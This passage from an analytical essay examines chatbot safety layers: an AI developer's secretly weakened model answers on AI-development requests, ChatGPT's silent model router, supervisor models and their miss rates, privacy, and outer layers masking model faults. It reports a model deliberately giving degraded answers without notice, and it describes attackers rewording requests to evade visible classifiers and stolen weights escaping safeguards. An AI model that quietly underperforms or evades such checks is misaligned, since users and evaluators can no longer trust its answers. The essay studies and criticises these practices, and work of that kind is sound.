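Such methods can make an answer wrong as well as less detailed. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

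Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That sounds negligible, but if those organisations used Fable about as much as other customers, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Suppose that every weakened answer is poor and that 5% of Fable's other answers are poor too. For these organisations:

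share of poor answers caused by the limits = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 90%

They probably use Fable more heavily than most customers, which would lower the figure. For a customer with the average rate of 0.03%, the share would be below 1%. Neither customer could tell which poor answers were deliberate.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argued against the policy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent. He objected instead to a model becoming less intelligent without notice, which he called "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a fallback for AI research too, and suspected that the measure mainly protected the company's lead.

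Other critics feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably. An evaluator can label or discard a result when Fable visibly falls back to Opus, but would publish a misleading score if the limits were hidden. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by Goldman, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the limits themselves, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

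Anthropic wanted the limits because it feared speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its defence of the secrecy, reproduced by Willison, was that secretly weakening an answer isn't always wrong. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until no flag appears. The classifier then needs a wider margin to catch the reworded versions, so it flags more harmless requests. When the safeguard is hidden, an attacker who gets a fluent answer and no flag doesn't know whether to try again. Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard could therefore be targeted more narrowly, with "very few false positives".

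This reasoning is plausible, but a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, complain or try another model. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and saw it fall back to Opus. By the time the writer published the example, the question was getting a normal answer. A user who doesn't know her answer has been weakened may act on it, and Anthropic won't hear about the mistake.

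Secrecy is also least effective against the people it targets. A rival laboratory can run the code that Fable writes and compare its speed with that of another model's code, while a student may have no way to check. The extra false positives may also have been temporary, since by September Anthropic listed its visible classifier for AI development among those with its lowest false positive rates.

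On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. The company kept the limits, partly for national-security reasons. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. That justifies having limits but not hiding them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise calls Anthropic's reasons for the limits legitimate and the secrecy a serious mistake. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

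### The complaints about ChatGPT's router

OpenAI had faced similar anger nine months earlier. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

By the end of the month, paying users were complaining of "silent overrides", Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system switched models for one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users got no other notice, according to The Decoder, and one user's tests suggested that even harmless personal messages often went to the stricter model.

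| | ChatGPT's router, 2025 | Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sensitive or emotional messages | Requests about developing frontier models |
| Change | Another model answers, which OpenAI considers safer for the subject | The same model gives a deliberately weaker answer |
| Announcement | A blog post weeks earlier | The system card on launch day |
| Sign in the conversation | At first none unless the user asked, later a note under some replies | None |
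| Outcome | Still in use that November | Anthropic promised to make them visible a day after launch |

Labelling rerouted replies did not end the complaints. *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's explanation of the label "Used GPT-5" under these replies. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, by a user who had seen this label, still objects to the switch, partly because it changed the tone of creative and emotional conversations.

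In November, Reddit users asked OpenAI's staff for a way to turn the router off. The Decoder reports that the router had reacted to people venting about work and to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons. The discussion drew more than 1,200 comments, mostly from unusually engaged and technically skilled users, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

A notice addresses the objection about secrecy, but not the objection that the company is being paternalistic by overriding adults' choices.

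EmoGuard's advice to the companion is also hidden, so the lonely user would not know why her companion had started asking about her friends, but this seems less serious. Telling her at sign-up that a second model advises the companion would probably be enough, because the advice isn't meant to withhold anything she asked for. If an answer does leave out information a user requested, she needs a notice with that answer, since she may act on the incomplete answer. The notice doesn't have to say which rule caused the omission.

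### Who supervises the supervisor?

Another objection is that a supervisory agent only moves the problem:

1. A chatbot makes too many mistakes for a company to leave it unsupervised.
2. A supervisory agent is also a language model, and it makes the same mistakes.
3. It therefore needs a supervisor, which needs another supervisor, and so on.
4. Therefore, the last supervisor is always unsupervised, and the user is no safer than before.

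The argument depends on the claim that the supervisor makes the same mistakes as the chatbot. If it makes different ones, it can help without being reliable:

harmful replies left = chatbot's harmful replies × share that the supervisor misses

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and the supervisor misses 40% of those, which is roughly SHIELD's miss rate in its test. If it handles the rest properly, 0.4% of replies are still harmful, which is an improvement even though nobody supervises the supervisor. A second supervisor with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.16% if its errors were independent of the first's, but would change nothing if it missed the same replies. Every supervisor also adds false alarms, so a company should stop adding supervisors when another would do more harm than good.

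One reason to expect the supervisor to make different mistakes from the chatbot is that its task is narrower. A companion chatbot has to stay in character and keep the conversation going, while its supervisor only has to notice certain faults. The Critical Analysis Filter's results give this some support, but its judges had a manual to check against. A narrow task can still be very difficult. Smith and colleagues' language-model detector, for example, failed to recognise subtle manipulation.

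There is better evidence for giving the supervisor different information. DISARM, which could read the manipulative chatbot's plans, gave effective warnings without a detector. Anthropic's text classifier worked better when paired with a probe that reads Claude's internal state than with a second text classifier. Showing the supervisor less may also help. If an attacker has spent an hour persuading the chatbot that a harmful task is legitimate, a supervisor that sees only the final answer hasn't read those arguments.

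The supervisor can also come from a different model family. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that checks a chatbot's replies, by default using a model from another provider. It cites research that found privacy and security warnings work better when they come from a third party. That finding is a good reason to want a supervisor independent of the chatbot company's interests, but it doesn't show that models from different companies make different mistakes. None of the study's three research questions covers this, and the classifiers in Karne's study often missed the same requests although they came from several developers. Researchers could test it by giving supervisors from the chatbot's own family and from others the same set of the chatbot's failures, then comparing what each misses.

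In practice, the chain of supervisors ends with people, who test the last supervisor on examples they have labelled. These labels are imperfect too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

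### Judging how someone lives

If clinicians disagree this often about a chatbot's reply, a supervisor that assesses a user's whole way of life needs a strong justification. The objection combines privacy with paternalism:

1. To detect emotional dependence, a supervisor must read intimate conversations, probably over weeks.
2. To decide whether the dependence is unhealthy, it must judge how the user should live.
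3. Adults are entitled to keep such conversations private and to make such judgements for themselves.
4. Therefore, a supervisor that tracks emotional dependence wrongs adult users, even when it is right about them.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers people's motives from their behaviour, warns that an authoritative tone can hide subjective judgements. For example, "You rely on your companion too much" is partly an opinion about friendship, even though it sounds like a diagnosis.

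Some chatbot users already worry about privacy. In interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), 11 participants feared that their conversations might be exposed to others, especially people they knew, and seven were concerned about how the platforms monitored and used their data. One participant contrasted this with marriage, where the law protects some private conversations from forced testimony. These people confided in a chatbot despite their fears, but they may not want a supervisory agent to read their conversations too.

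A supervisor would also have to read the conversations of many people who don't need it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. To find one of them, a supervisor would have to examine the conversations of about 670 people (1 ÷ 0.0015). With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, both invented figures, its precision would be:

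precision = (0.90 × 0.0015) ÷ (0.90 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 12%

About seven in eight of the people the supervisor flagged would have no such attachment. Companion apps probably have a much higher share of attached users, so a supervisor there would read fewer conversations for each attached user it found, and a smaller share of its flags would be wrong.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) offers one answer to the charge of paternalism by proposing that conversational agents act as fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests first, as lawyers do. If a user asks for tips on the best vape, an overbearing agent might refuse because vaping is unhealthy. The paper argues that a fiduciary should instead give guidance and respect the user's choice. A supervisor could similarly tell the lonely user what it has noticed and leave the decision to her.

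A better reply is that the supervisor can judge the chatbot's behaviour rather than how the user should live. Users without a supervisor still face judgement from the chatbot itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which a chatbot told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers, while users repeatedly asked for its approval. A supervisor like SHIELD only has to decide whether a commercial product should tell a user that her friends never really listened to her, not how many evenings she ought to spend with them. That is still a value judgement, but one that many more people would accept.

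A supervisor that judged only the companion would miss some of the people it might help. If a lonely user gave up her friends while the companion did nothing wrong, the supervisor would not act. To notice her withdrawal, it would have to track her life over time, and the objection applies in full to a supervisor that does this without her agreement.

### Consent, age and the choice of supervisor

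Safety Nudges shows how supervision could work with the user's consent. Users install the extension themselves, adjust its sensitivity and pause it when they like. It marks questionable passages but doesn't block or change the chatbot's replies. Elangovan and colleagues tested it for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users. Nearly all reported greater awareness of potential harms. This did not necessarily change their behaviour, but one participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot replied with flattery.

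Choosing an independent supervisor reduces the user's privacy. The extension sends each new exchange, with some of the recent conversation, to an outside language model. Using a model from a different provider than the chatbot's may make the supervisor more independent, but a second company then processes the user's chats.

Voluntary supervision will also miss some of the people who need it most. A user absorbed in a companion chatbot may never install a supervisor, or may pause it after the first unwelcome warning. She could choose its settings in advance and agree that switching it off takes effect only after a day. That would preserve her choice while making the supervisor harder to abandon on a bad evening. Researchers would have to find out whether people accept this.

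Children can't consent in the same way, so other people decide for them. OpenAI's parental controls, announced in the same post as the router, let a parent link to a teenager's account, disable memory and chat history, and be notified if the system detects acute distress. An alert might save a life, but it could also make matters worse if the distress is about something at home. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) cites research in which parents and experts preferred different protections for young users, so letting adults decide doesn't settle what the supervisor should do.

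Treating teenagers differently also requires knowing which users are teenagers. Checking identity documents creates another privacy problem, and guessing age from conversation will put some adults under rules meant for children. Users complained about ChatGPT's router, which Nield compared to being made to watch television with the parental controls locked on.

The company that runs the chatbot is an awkward supervisor for adults. Elangovan and colleagues point out that AI companies have an incentive to maximise engagement, which may conflict with users' welfare. A companion app's own supervisor could be lenient about behaviour that keeps people chatting. A single standard for everyone would be a poor solution, since *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) argues that psychological safety depends on the user and the context. It seems reasonable for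 a company to check its own chatbot's conduct for all users and say so, but to track an adult's dependence over time only if that person agrees and can choose who does it.

### Faults behind the layer

A supervisor that works well can create a different problem by masking the faults of the model behind it:

1. An outer layer corrects a model's faults before users see them.
2. Developers have less reason to repair faults that users don't see.
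3. The same model also runs in places where the layer is absent.
4. Therefore, the layer leaves people in those places exposed to faults that the developer might otherwise have repaired.

Mythos 5's lapses in conversations about suicide and self-harm fit this pattern, because the system prompt that largely corrects them is used only on Claude's own website and apps. A layer can also be missing by accident. For example, Anthropic's biology classifiers never checked some contractors' conversations.

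Anyone who stole the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share would have the model without its classifiers or any other outer layer. Anthropic's system card says a sophisticated, well-resourced state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities. The company did not believe such attackers were prioritizing this.

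The usual reply is that no single layer of a defence has to be complete. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic combines classifiers with controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses 90%, a classifier stops 90% of the rest, and later review prevents harm in half of the remaining cases. If the layers fail independently:

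harmful outcomes = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 5

Without the classifier, there would be 50. If someone stole the weights, neither the classifier nor the review would apply, and there would be 100, or up to 1,000 if the thief retrained the model to stop refusing.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a layer because it is incomplete, but it doesn't address the premise that developers have less reason to repair faults that users don't see. Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence for that premise. The company found the self-harm problem in testing, published it and said it was working on a correction in training for future models, so the system prompt did not hide the problem from the company. But Anthropic released the model with the fault, which would have been harder to justify if the prompt had not corrected most of the problem.

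Developers can guard against masking by testing a model with and without its outer layers and publishing both results. Anthropic does this for some abilities. On Terminal-Bench, a programming test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with about a fifth of Fable's attempts falling back to Opus. For a company that wants to build a companion app, the most useful comparison would be how the model handles conversations about self-harm with and without Anthropic's system prompt, because the company's own prompt would have to make up the difference.
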